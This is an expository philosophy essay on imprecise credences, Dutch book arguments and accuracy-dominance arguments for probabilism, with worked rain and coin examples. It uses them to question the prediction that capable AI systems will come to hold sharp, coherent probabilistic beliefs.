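# Do accuracy-dominance arguments imply that advanced AI systems will hold sharp probabilistic beliefs?

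## Credences, coherence, imprecision and the prediction about AI

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies which degrees of belief are rational. The traditional view is that a rational agent's degrees of belief are exact numbers that obey the laws of probability. Philosophers have defended this view mainly with two kinds of argument. In Dutch book arguments, they claim that an agent who breaks the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In accuracy-dominance arguments, they claim that for any such agent, some other set of degrees of belief would be closer to the truth however the world turned out.

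Some writers on artificial intelligence base a prediction on this work. They reason that if breaking the laws of probability puts a system at a disadvantage, the pressures that make a system capable should also remove the violations, and a sufficiently capable system will believe roughly as an ideal Bayesian would. Part of that prediction depends on an old philosophical dispute about whether rational degrees of belief have to be exact numbers.

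### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not breaks the probability axioms, because the two credences add up to more than 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the axioms assign 0 to a proposition that cannot be true, 1 to one that cannot be false, and a value between 0 and 1 to any other. They also require that p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y) if X and Y cannot both be true. Rain and no rain cannot both happen, and one of them must, so the agent's credences in them should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3.

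Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, and probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent. Coherence is a modest requirement because many different sets of credences satisfy it. The agent could become coherent by cutting its credence in a dry day to 0.3, cutting its credence in rain to 0.4, or changing both. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara a credence of 0.99 is also coherent, provided they give a dry day there 0.01.

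Credences guide action through expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each, and on the standard theory the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, works through a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not. For someone whose credence in rain is 0.2, and who values each dollar equally, the expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80. Refusing brings $0, so the agent accepts. The calculation fails if the agent has credence 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A guaranteed $10 would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = $13, because the weights add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

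Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, describes a credence's accuracy as its closeness to the truth, so a credence of 1 in a truth or 0 in a falsehood is perfectly accurate. A scoring rule measures inaccuracy by assigning each credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true. The commonly used Brier score is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If it rains, the agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain takes a total penalty of (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.45. If it stays dry, the penalty is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.65.

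### Sets of probability functions

A belief state is sharp, or precise, when a single probability function represents it. It is imprecise when representing it takes a set of probability functions, called its credal set. The lowest value that any function in the set gives a proposition is the proposition's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability (strictly, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since the set may not contain functions that reach those values). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have complete and exact opinions, which collectively represent one person's beliefs.

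Suppose a credal set contains every probability function that gives rain a value between 0.4 and 0.7. Each function gives a dry day one minus its value for rain, so the values for a dry day run from 0.3 to 0.6. The upper probabilities of rain and a dry day are therefore 0.7 and 0.6. These numbers were incoherent as credences, but they are acceptable as upper probabilities because every function in the set obeys the axioms. Upper probabilities may sum to more than 1, because the upper probability of a claim equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, and the two maximum values come from different functions. The intervals are only a summary of the set because they omit how the values are paired, such as that the function giving rain 0.7 gives a dry day 0.3.

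On the usual reading, an agent is definitely more confident in one proposition than in another only if every function in the credal set ranks them that way. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder) adopts this reading. The agent in the rain example is more confident of rain than of an event with a known chance of 0.3, but has no ranking between rain and heads on a fair coin, since some of the functions put rain above 0.5 and others put it below. When the agent learns new evidence E, it conditionalizes each function p in the set on E, so that the new value for X is p(X and E) divided by p(E).

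It is harder to say how an agent with this set of credence functions should choose. Elga's bet on rain has an expected gain of between $17.60 and $33.80 across the set, so it is worth taking on every function. An even $10 bet on rain ranges from an expected loss of $2 to an expected gain of $4, so it is worth taking on some functions and not on others. Elga's case against imprecise credences rests on the difficulty of saying what a rational agent should do in situations like the second.

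### Two coins

Schoenfield motivates imprecise credences by comparing two coins. The only relevant evidence about whether the first will land heads is that it is fair, and everyone agrees that the credence in heads should be 0.5. For the second, the mystery coin, the only evidence is that the objective chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Defenders of what Schoenfield calls the standard imprecise view want a credal set with a function for every value in that range, so that heads gets the interval [0.05, 0.95].

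That interval differs from a sharp credence of 0.5, although both seem to express having no idea. Someone with a sharp 0.5 in heads is less confident of heads than of an event with a known chance of 0.51, and more confident of heads than of an event with a known chance of 0.49. Someone with the interval ranks heads neither above nor below either event, or any other event whose known chance lies strictly inside the range. A defender of sharp credences can reply that suspending judgement just is having a credence of 0.5. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that 0.5 then does not distinguish suspending judgement from having strong evidence for a chance of one half.

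Imprecision also differs from spreading one's credence over several possible chances. An orthodox Bayesian who does not know a coin's chance of heads can have a credence for each hypothesis about it, and the result is still a single probability function with an exact value for heads. Ignorance of the chance also doesn't always lead to an interval. Vallinder reports a case of Joyce's in which a coin is drawn at random from an urn of coins with unknown biases, where for every coin that lands heads with chance α there is another that lands heads with chance 1 − α. The drawn coin could have any chance of heads, but every distribution over the chances that fits the evidence is symmetrical and averages to 0.5. Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepts a sharp 0.5 here. The evidence about the mystery coin does not guarantee this symmetry.

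For AI, the most important confusion to avoid is between an imprecise credence and an exact one that is hard to find. A person may have a definite credence that they cannot identify by introspection, or may lack the time to work out what their evidence supports. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, separates the descriptive thesis that human minds are too coarse for there to be any real difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001 from the normative thesis that even an idealized thinker should sometimes have no exact credence. Only the normative thesis is in dispute here. More computing power would reduce the fuzziness that comes from limited computation, but not the fuzziness that comes from the evidence.

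Everyday examples tend to blur the two. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, and expects most readers to find this silly. They probably will, but readers of the essay made two replies that a defender of sharp credences could use. One is that exactness is an ideal for reasoners to approximate, and the other is that the extra digits merely suggest a stability the estimate does not have. Both replies are compatible with the idea that an ideal reasoner would have some exact number.

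Elga's example is better designed. A stranger on the street pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. He tries 54%, 91% and 18%, but there is no reason to choose any of them, because there are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetries. Most people also have next to no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but the answer there is plainly close to 50%. Elga ultimately rejects interval answers because of the betting argument, but he first explains with great care why an interval such as [0.1, 0.8] is tempting for the bag. It would seem to remain the right attitude even for an agent with the same evidence and unlimited computers and brain upgrades.

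### Does a sharp credence say more than the evidence?

The philosopher James M. Joyce turned the intuition into an argument. In a 2005 paper, he objects that an agent with a sharp 0.5 is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out" the other possible chances, when the evidence leaves every chance in the range open. Joyce thinks the belief state should leave them all open too, with one function for each. His example is an urn, and Schoenfield applies the passage to the mystery coin.

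The natural reply is that a credence in heads should be the mean of the possible chances, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Someone with no reason to favour any chance between 0.05 and 0.95 spreads their credence evenly over that range and arrives at a credence of 0.5 in heads, without ruling out any of those chances. Carr argues that a credence of 0.5 in heads is a partial belief about how a coin will land, whereas certainty that the chance is 0.5 is a full belief about the coin, and that someone can consistently have the credence while doubting that the chance is 0.5.

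Suppose both coins land heads three times in a row. Someone who knew the fair coin was fair keeps a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads next. Someone who spread their credence evenly over the mystery coin's possible chances moves from 0.5 to 0.76, because three heads favour the higher chances. Philosophers call a credence's stability under new evidence its "resilience". It lets someone with sharp credences represent both a probability and how much evidence supports it. The averaging reply seems to answer the charge that a credence of 0.5 rules out the other chances.

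Carr quotes a harder version of the argument from Joyce (2010). It concerns a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If credence is spread evenly over that range, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable in a hundred tosses, so the credence in fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17/101. That is slightly more than 1/6, the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone who knows nothing about the coin is thus committed to thinking it a mistake to bet on the die rather than on fewer than 17 heads. Such meagre evidence seems too weak to support so fine a judgement.

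The objection is now to the even spread that produced 0.5 rather than to the number itself. Many other spreads also give 0.5. An agent who put half its credence on a 0.05 chance of heads and half on a 0.95 chance would also start at 0.5 for the mystery coin, but after three heads it would be at about 0.95, while the even spreader would be at 0.76. The evidence doesn't favour either way of learning. The usual tie-breaker is the principle of indifference, which says to divide credence equally among possibilities that one has no reason to rank, but its answers depend on how one lists the possibilities. Vallinder illustrates this with an urn of marbles of completely unknown colours. The credence in drawing black is 1/2 if the possibilities are black and not black, but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English.

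Carr accepts that the evidence may fail to single out a credence, but denies that the agent's credence should therefore be imprecise. An agent can have a sharp credence in heads while being uncertain which credence is rational. Carr adds that intervals face the same objection. If no evidence about the stranger's bag favours 0.44 over 0.45, it is hard to see how any could favour the interval [0.2, 0.8] over [0.2, 0.80001]. This difficulty is easy to miss in the mystery coin example because the coin's description supplies the endpoints. A defender of imprecision could use the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown, but people almost never know chances, so nearly all their uncertain beliefs would be maximally imprecise.

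Fully respecting the evidence creates another problem, which Vallinder calls belief inertia. Suppose the credal set for the mystery coin contains every distribution over the chances that the evidence allows. However many heads come up, the set will still contain some distribution so tightly concentrated around 0.05 that the run has barely shifted it. The agent's interval for heads on the next toss is therefore as wide after a thousand heads in a row as it was at the start. Starting with a smaller set avoids the inertia, but the evidence doesn't determine which smaller set to choose. Vallinder concludes that the imprecise Bayesian has to admit a large subjective element in that choice, which removes much of the advantage over an ordinary Bayesian who picks a single function.

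The evidential case is therefore weaker than its examples suggest. The bag and the harder coin argument make it plausible that a perfectly rational agent could lack an exact credence, but they do not establish Joyce's intended conclusion that having one would be irrational. Even the weaker conclusion is a problem for the prediction about AI, because if rationality permits imprecise credences without requiring them, a system could be fully rational without ever becoming sharp.

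### The prediction and its three parts

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts that strong, general optimization will remove behaviour that is plainly worse than some alternative that requires few resources, until humans can no longer predict any particular incoherence in the resulting agent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a companion essay from 2017 on the same website, discusses how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities, using the example of a speaker who assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails. A critical essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument from two premises: agents that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative, and sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies. The conclusion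 is that those systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility. The strongest form of the prediction is that capable AI systems will come to have one exact credence in each proposition, and that these credences will be coherent.

The prediction that advanced AI systems will hold sharp probabilistic beliefs conflates three claims. The first is probabilism, the claim that rational credences are coherent. The second is that rational credences are sharp. The third is that capable AI systems will have rational credences, whatever those turn out to be like.

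Probabilism does not entail sharpness. In the credal set that gives rain the interval [0.4, 0.7], every function obeys the axioms, but no single function represents the whole state. Standard definitions can combine the two requirements. Vallinder's statement of traditional probabilism, for instance, requires a rational agent to have a single credence function that assigns a real number to each proposition and obeys the axioms. The imprecise version keeps the axioms and drops the demand for a single function. An argument against credences of 0.7 and 0.6 is an argument against breaking the axioms, so ruling out a set of functions that all obey them takes a further argument. Elga notes that sharpness does not require everyone with the same evidence to agree. One rational onlooker might be at 54% for toothpaste and another at 18%, so long as each has an exact figure.

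Neither thesis about rationality entails the claim about AI systems. A proof that some pattern of belief is irrational does not prevent anything from having it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes this point about coherence arguments generally and locates their influence in incentives, since an agent may have reason to reform itself, or the process that produces the agent may favour coherent ones. The strength of those incentives depends on the particular system and how people build it. Even Arbital grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any bounded agent, and that some designs may avoid the pressure entirely. Likewise, even if rational credences may be imprecise, an AI system could still have exact ones because its developers had trained it to output a single number.

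## The Dutch book argument and what it assumes about betting prices

The best-known defence of probabilism is an argument about betting. In a 1926 paper, Frank Ramsey remarked almost in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, who would then lose whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), identified degrees of belief with betting rates and called them coherent when nobody could exploit them in this way.

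The bets in the argument are tickets. A rain ticket pays its holder $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain supposedly values the ticket at exactly 70 cents, so it is equally willing to buy or sell one at that price. Selling a ticket means taking the 70 cents now and owing the buyer $1 if it rains.

Suppose the same agent has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bookie sells it a rain ticket for $0.70 and a no-rain ticket for $0.60. The agent has paid $1.30, and exactly one ticket will pay $1, so it loses $0.30 whether or not it rains. The bookie can arrange this without a forecast. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.3, the bookie would buy the tickets from the agent instead. The agent would collect $0.70 and owe $1 on one of the tickets, so it would again lose $0.30.

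### From prices to a sure loss

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, breaks the reasoning into four premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. An agent's credences match its betting prices.
2. If a set of betting prices breaks the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
3. If such a set of bets exists, a bookie could inflict a sure loss on the agent.
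4. An agent open to a sure loss in this way is irrational.

It follows that an agent with incoherent credences is irrational by an ideal standard, one that suits agents who know every logical truth. The bookie need not be cunning, since an incompetent one might offer the same bets by accident.

The second premise is a theorem, proved one axiom at a time. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then owe $1 on it. An agent that prices a certainty at 90 cents will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. For additivity, suppose X and Y cannot both be true. An X ticket and a Y ticket together pay the same as a single ticket on "X or Y". If the agent's price for the single ticket is higher than its combined price for the other two, the bookie sells the agent the single ticket and buys the other two from the agent. The payouts cancel,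 and the agent loses the difference in price. If the single ticket is cheaper, the bookie reverses the trades.

Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives the general form. Let the agent's prices for n tickets be μ₁, …, μₙ, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th ticket pays and 0 if it does not. The bookie chooses a number cᵢ for each ticket, positive if the agent is to buy and negative if it is to sell. The agent's net gain is then

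c₁(X₁ − μ₁) + c₂(X₂ − μ₂) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − μₙ).

De Finetti showed that the bookie can make this sum negative in every possible outcome if and only if the prices break the axioms. Miranda and Destercke (2014) give a more convenient form of this condition for an agent that has priced only a few propositions. The bookie cannot guarantee the agent a loss exactly when some probability function reproduces all of the agent's prices.

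The "only if" half, the converse theorem, matters as much as the "if" half. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. Without it, people with coherent prices might be open to sure losses too. Hájek compares the incomplete argument to a warning that people who break some rule will eventually die, which is equally true of people who keep it. The proof of the converse is short. If a probability function p reproduces the prices, then every purchase or sale at those prices has an expected gain of zero under p. Any finite combination also has an expected gain of zero, which would be impossible if the combination lost money in every outcome.

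### Do credences fix prices?

The Dutch book theorem is about betting prices, so it bears on belief only if credences determine those prices, and often they don't. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at terrible odds to get it. A bet on a claim that nobody will ever be able to check is worth little, however probable the claim. The usual fix is to state the stakes in utility instead of money. But the standard way to define utility relies on a theorem of the kind Ramsey proved, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented by a utility function and a probability function. Hájek observes that this theorem would already be an argument for probabilism, which would make the Dutch book argument redundant.

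The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports a subtler problem, which it credits to the philosopher Brian Hedden. A price of 70 cents is usually called fair because it gives the bet an expected value of zero: 0.7 × $0.30 − 0.3 × $0.70 = 0. The 0.3 here is one minus the credence in rain. But the agent's actual credence in no rain is 0.6, which makes the expected value 0.7 × $0.30 − 0.6 × $0.70 = −$0.21. An agent that weighted each outcome by its own credence in that outcome would therefore turn the bet down. It would pay at most 0.7/1.3, or about 54 cents, for the rain ticket and 0.6/1.3, or about 46 cents, for the no-rain ticket. Those prices sum to $1, so the two tickets no longer produce a sure loss, even though the agent's credences are incoherent. The pricing premise therefore assumes that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, which is a good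 part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

A follower of de Finetti can answer that a credence is just a price at which the agent would bet either way. That makes the premise true by definition, but then the conclusion is about betting dispositions. Anyone who thinks beliefs are more than betting dispositions will want a further argument.

### Are bets that are acceptable singly acceptable together?

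The bookie in the rain example sells two tickets, but an agent willing to buy each ticket on its own might not be willing to buy both. The argument therefore needs a package assumption, namely that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) makes this assumption explicit by splitting the pricing premise into two parts, one for the fair price of a single bet and the other for the price of a book of bets.

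The assumption fails in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 gambles but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Stating the stakes in utility instead of money deals with cases like this one, but not with cases in which placing one bet changes the probability of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him to bet on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, he should be less confident about her mood. The assumption can also fail for infinite packages of bets. In a story by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely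 many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all she will be expelled.

None of this helps the agent with the two rain tickets much, because the stakes are small and buying one ticket does not affect the weather or the other ticket's value. But it does make the conclusion less general. If the argument covers only bets that do not interfere with each other, an agent could be incoherent about the propositions where bets do interfere, and no Dutch book would count against it, although probabilists want to condemn that incoherence too.

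### Does a possible sure loss show a fault in belief?

An agent can avoid every Dutch book by declining to bet, and most people never meet a bookie who would try one. Hájek points out that the mere possibility of a bad outcome is a poor reason for anything. A traveller who stays away from Venice cannot die a painful death there, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. Even a real and likely loss might show only that incoherence is imprudent. The philosopher David Christensen remarks that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured people with incoherent credences, it would be unwise to have them, but they would not be defective as beliefs.

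Christensen also describes a case in which a sure loss arises without any irrational belief. Easwaran and Stern discuss it at length in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband's credence in rain is 25% and his wife's is 50%. A bookie offers each of them a bet. The husband loses $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't, while the wife wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is fair by the credence of the spouse who accepts it, but together the couple loses $1 whether or not it rains. Neither spouse is irrational, because two people can reasonably disagree about the weather. Christensen aimed the example at arguments about how one person's beliefs should change over time, and he did not object to Dutch books against a single person at a single moment. Still, the example shows that a sure loss is evidence of irrationality only when it can be traced to something wrong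 in one agent's outlook.

Ramsey's own account seems to supply this. He thought that someone with incoherent degrees of belief would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, which he called absurd. Later philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, treat the bookie as a way to dramatize that inconsistency. In the example, the two rain tickets together are just a guaranteed dollar. The agent values them at $1.30 when it prices them separately and at $1 when it recognizes this. Refusing to bet would not stop it from valuing the same thing in two ways.

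This version still relies on the link between credences and prices and on the package assumption, so it does not show that incoherent credences are defective in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that, given idealizing assumptions about how credences bear on options, the argument shows that incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates things. That seems about right, and it is a substantial result for any agent that uses its credences to make decisions.

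### The mirror-image objection

In papers from 2005 and 2008, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, Hájek points out that reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. The agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 is as willing to sell the two tickets as to buy them. If a customer buys both, the agent collects $1.30, pays out $1 and keeps $0.30 whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a Czech book. An agent with coherent prices that trades only at exactly those prices can never make a sure gain, for the same reason that it can never suffer a sure loss. So if openness to a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, openness to a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to be.

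Hájek replies that agents will accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent that values a ticket at 50 cents will trade at that price, but it will also buy for less and sell for more. Suppose a coherent agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and a bookie offers both tickets at 45 cents each. The agent buys them for 90 cents and makes a sure 10 cents. Once favourable bets are included, coherent agents can also make sure gains, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, which restores the asymmetry the argument needs.

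An agent with incoherent betting prices could still profit if the bookies around it were generous, so how much it loses in practice depends on whom it trades with. The Dutch book argument is most persuasive if the sure loss is a symptom of giving one thing two values, because the agent has that flaw whichever side of the trade it is on.

### One price or two

Everything so far concerns an agent that has exactly one price for each ticket. Hájek explicitly starts by assuming that the agent's highest buying price equals its lowest selling price. De Finetti's theory requires the agent to name a single number and then take whichever side of the bet its opponent chooses. The argument therefore assumes sharpness in its first premise, before sure loss comes up.

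The statistician Cedric Smith relaxed the rule in 1961, and Peter Williams did the same independently in the 1970s. They let the agent name two prices for a ticket, a highest price at which it will buy and a lowest price at which it will sell. Between the two it need not trade. Peter Walley developed the idea into a full theory in a 1991 book. On this approach a proposition's lower probability is the agent's highest buying price for a $1 ticket on it, and the upper probability is the lowest selling price. (Strictly, these are limits, and the theory leaves open what the agent does at the limit itself.)

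Take the interval [0.1, 0.8], which Elga considered for the proposition that the next object out of the stranger's bag will be toothpaste. Call the proposition H. The interval for not-H is then [0.2, 0.9], and the agent's prices are:

| Ticket | Buys at up to | Sells at no less than |
|---|---|---|
| H | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| not-H | $0.20 | $0.90 |

A bookie can no longer guarantee a profit with the trick that worked on the rain tickets. If the agent buys both tickets, it pays at most $0.30 and receives $1. If it sells both, it collects at least $1.70 and owes $1. Mixing purchases and sales doesn't help the bookie either, because selling H at $0.80 has the same payoffs as buying not-H at $0.20. In both cases the agent gains 80 cents if H is false and loses 20 cents if H is true, so it can lose money but is not certain to.

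No package of the trades in the table loses the agent money both if H is true and if H is false, however many tickets of each kind the bookie includes. Any value in the interval can be used to show this, for example 0.5. The agent buys each ticket for less than 50 cents and sells it for more, so someone with a sharp credence of 0.5 in H would regard every trade as favourable. Calculated with that credence, any package of these trades therefore has a positive expected gain, whereas a package that lost money in both cases would have a negative one.

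Separate buying and selling prices also explain why 0.7 and 0.6 are acceptable as upper probabilities. Upper probabilities are selling prices, and an agent that sells both tickets at these prices takes in $1.30 and pays out $1. If it had instead agreed to buy both tickets at these prices, it would lose $0.30 whatever the outcome.

### Which prices avoid a sure loss

Walley's definition applies to any gamble f that pays an amount f(ω) in outcome ω. Write P(f) for the agent's highest buying price, and treat selling a gamble as buying its negative. As *Improved Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* states the condition, the prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles and all numbers λ₁, …, λₙ that are zero or greater,

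max over ω of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

This formula means that every package of purchases at the agent's own prices at least breaks even in some outcome. It is nearly de Finetti's formula, but his multipliers cᵢ could be positive or negative because the bookie could make the agent buy or sell at the same price. Here the multipliers cannot be negative, and a bookie who wants the agent to take the other side of a bet has to trade at a different price.

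In general, prices avoid sure loss if and only if there is at least one probability function under which each gamble's expected value is at least the agent's buying price and at most its selling price. One direction follows by the argument just given with 0.5. The other follows from a theorem about separating convex sets, and the accuracy argument for probabilism relies on much the same geometry. When the buying and selling prices coincide, the expected values must equal them, and the result reduces to de Finetti's theorem.

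The requirement is weaker than his, but it still rules out some prices. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, describes a game-show contestant who is about to draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. The contestant is willing to pay €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second. Together the prizes never pay more than €10,000, so no probability function could justify spending €10,500, and the contestant loses at least €500 whatever the colour. Miranda keeps the package assumption throughout, since any combination of acceptable purchases counts as acceptable. The imprecise agent is therefore safe entirely because it has two prices, and not because it refuses to add bets together.

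Walley also imposes a stronger condition, which he too calls coherence, though it applies to pairs of prices rather than single credences. It requires the agent to take account of what its own prices imply. Suppose the agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] would buy not-H at $0.20 but refused to sell H for less than $0.90. Nobody could inflict a sure loss on it, but it would accept a bet under one description and refuse it under another. Ramsey complained of this inconsistency, and two-price agents can avoid it. Walley (1999) states in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that lower probabilities are coherent in this sense exactly when they are the lowest values given by some non-empty set of probability functions, so any credal set meets the condition. Interpreting Dutch books as signs of inconsistency therefore gives no more support to sharpness than the literal interpretation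 about losing money.

Avoiding sure loss is easy. Hájek notes that an agent with the interval [0, 1] for everything is immune to all Dutch books, because it never pays anything for a ticket and never sells one for less than the full dollar. Such an agent would be useless for making decisions. Wheeler adds that a rational agent with two prices may forgo a sure gain, which raises a separate question about how it should choose. Critics of imprecise credences can fairly say that rationality requires more than immunity to sure loss, but they then need some other standard to show that the interval is a mistake.

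De Finetti himself saw little merit in separate buying and selling prices. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) recounts the objections that he and the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1962. De Finetti and Savage conceded that no real person would accept all the bets the theory calls for, but said that a gap between the two prices appears when someone has not thought the problem through as the ideal agent would. They compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. The area could be anything within a certain range as far as one can tell, but the triangle still has a definite area.

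The comparison fits a person who has an exact credence but cannot identify it. In the toothpaste case, it assumes that there is an exact credence to find, which is the point in dispute. Forcing the agent to name one price would not settle this, because an agent with no exact credence can still pick a number. For example, an agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] could announce $0.40 for H and $0.60 for not-H without exposing itself to a sure loss, and it could just as safely have announced $0.70 and $0.30.

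Even if all its premises are granted, the Dutch book argument therefore supports probabilism but not sharpness. To avoid a sure loss, an agent with one price per ticket needs prices that match a probability function. If the agent has separate buying and selling prices, it needs only that at least one probability function fits between them for every ticket. Narrowing [0.1, 0.8] to 0.5 would give the agent no extra protection against a sure loss.

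## The accuracy-dominance argument for probabilistic credences

At best, the Dutch book argument shows that incoherent credences make an agent evaluate bets badly. Many philosophers wanted to show that incoherence is a fault in the beliefs themselves, however the agent acts on them. The main attempt is the accuracy-dominance argument, which replaces lost money with distance from the truth.

The mathematics comes from de Finetti. His *Theory of Probability* (1974) considers an agent who receives a Brier-score penalty for each credence, and shows that if the credences are incoherent, other numbers would have given a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. In a 1998 paper, Joyce turned this into an argument about rational belief. His *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) uses scoring rules as a standard by which a third party can judge credences, whether or not the believer is trying to score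 well. Economists, by contrast, use them as incentives, for instance to dock a forecaster's pay after bad predictions.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, sets out the strongest version of the argument, which has three premises:

1. Accuracy is the only source of epistemic value for credences.
2. A continuous, strictly proper scoring rule measures how inaccurate they are.
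3. It is irrational to choose an option if some alternative is better in every possible world, provided that nothing even weakly dominates that alternative. (One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one.)

Given the second premise, it is a theorem that for every incoherent credence function there is a coherent one that is more accurate in every world, and that nothing even weakly dominates a coherent credence function. Together with the argument's premises, this theorem implies probabilism.

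### The rain example again

This table sets the Brier penalties for the agent's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain beside those for some alternatives:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

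The coherent pair (0.55, 0.45) beats the agent's credences by 0.045 whether or not it rains. Other coherent pairs also do better in both cases if they give rain a credence between about 0.526 and 0.570. But not every coherent pair guarantees an improvement. An agent who keeps the 0.7 and cuts the other credence to 0.3 does much better if it rains and much worse if it doesn't.

The pair (0.6, 0.5) also dominates the agent's credences, although it is incoherent and is itself dominated by (0.55, 0.45). The proviso in the third premise deals with such chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) motivates the proviso with a game of Pettigrew's. A player can take 2 units of utility for certain or name a whole number k, and then God gives the player either 2^(k−1) units or 2 − 1/2^(k−1) units. Naming k + 1 is better than naming k in either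 case, so every number is dominated by another, and only taking the 2 certain units is undominated. Yet naming 30 hardly seems irrational, since it risks about two billionths of a unit for a chance at more than 500 million. Being dominated makes an option irrational only if the chain of improvements stops somewhere, and with credences it stops at the coherent ones.

### The proof by projection

To see why there is always a better coherent option, we can plot the agent's credences as a point, with the credence in rain as the first coordinate and the credence in no rain as the second. Perfect accuracy is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent pairs form the line segment between these two points, because they are the weighted averages of the two. For example, (0.55, 0.45) is 0.55 × (1, 0) + 0.45 × (0, 1). The Brier score of any pair is the square of its distance from the endpoint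 that matches the actual weather.

The nearest point on the segment to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), and the line between these points meets the segment at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.6) to either end of the segment is the squared distance from (0.55, 0.45) to that end plus 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Moving to (0.55, 0.45) therefore reduces the squared distance by exactly 0.045, whether or not it rains.

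The same reasoning works for any finite number of propositions, as Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show in detail. Each possible world is now a list of zeros and ones, one for each proposition, and the coherent credence functions are all the weighted averages of those lists. They form a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let c be an incoherent credence function, c\* the nearest coherent one and v any possible world. Because the set is convex, the angle at c\* between the path to c and the path to v is at least a right angle, so

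|v − c|² ≥ |v − c\*|² + |c − c\*|².

Moving from c to c\* therefore reduces the penalty by at least |c − c\*|² in every world. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the nearest coherent credences to measure how incoherent a set of beliefs is.

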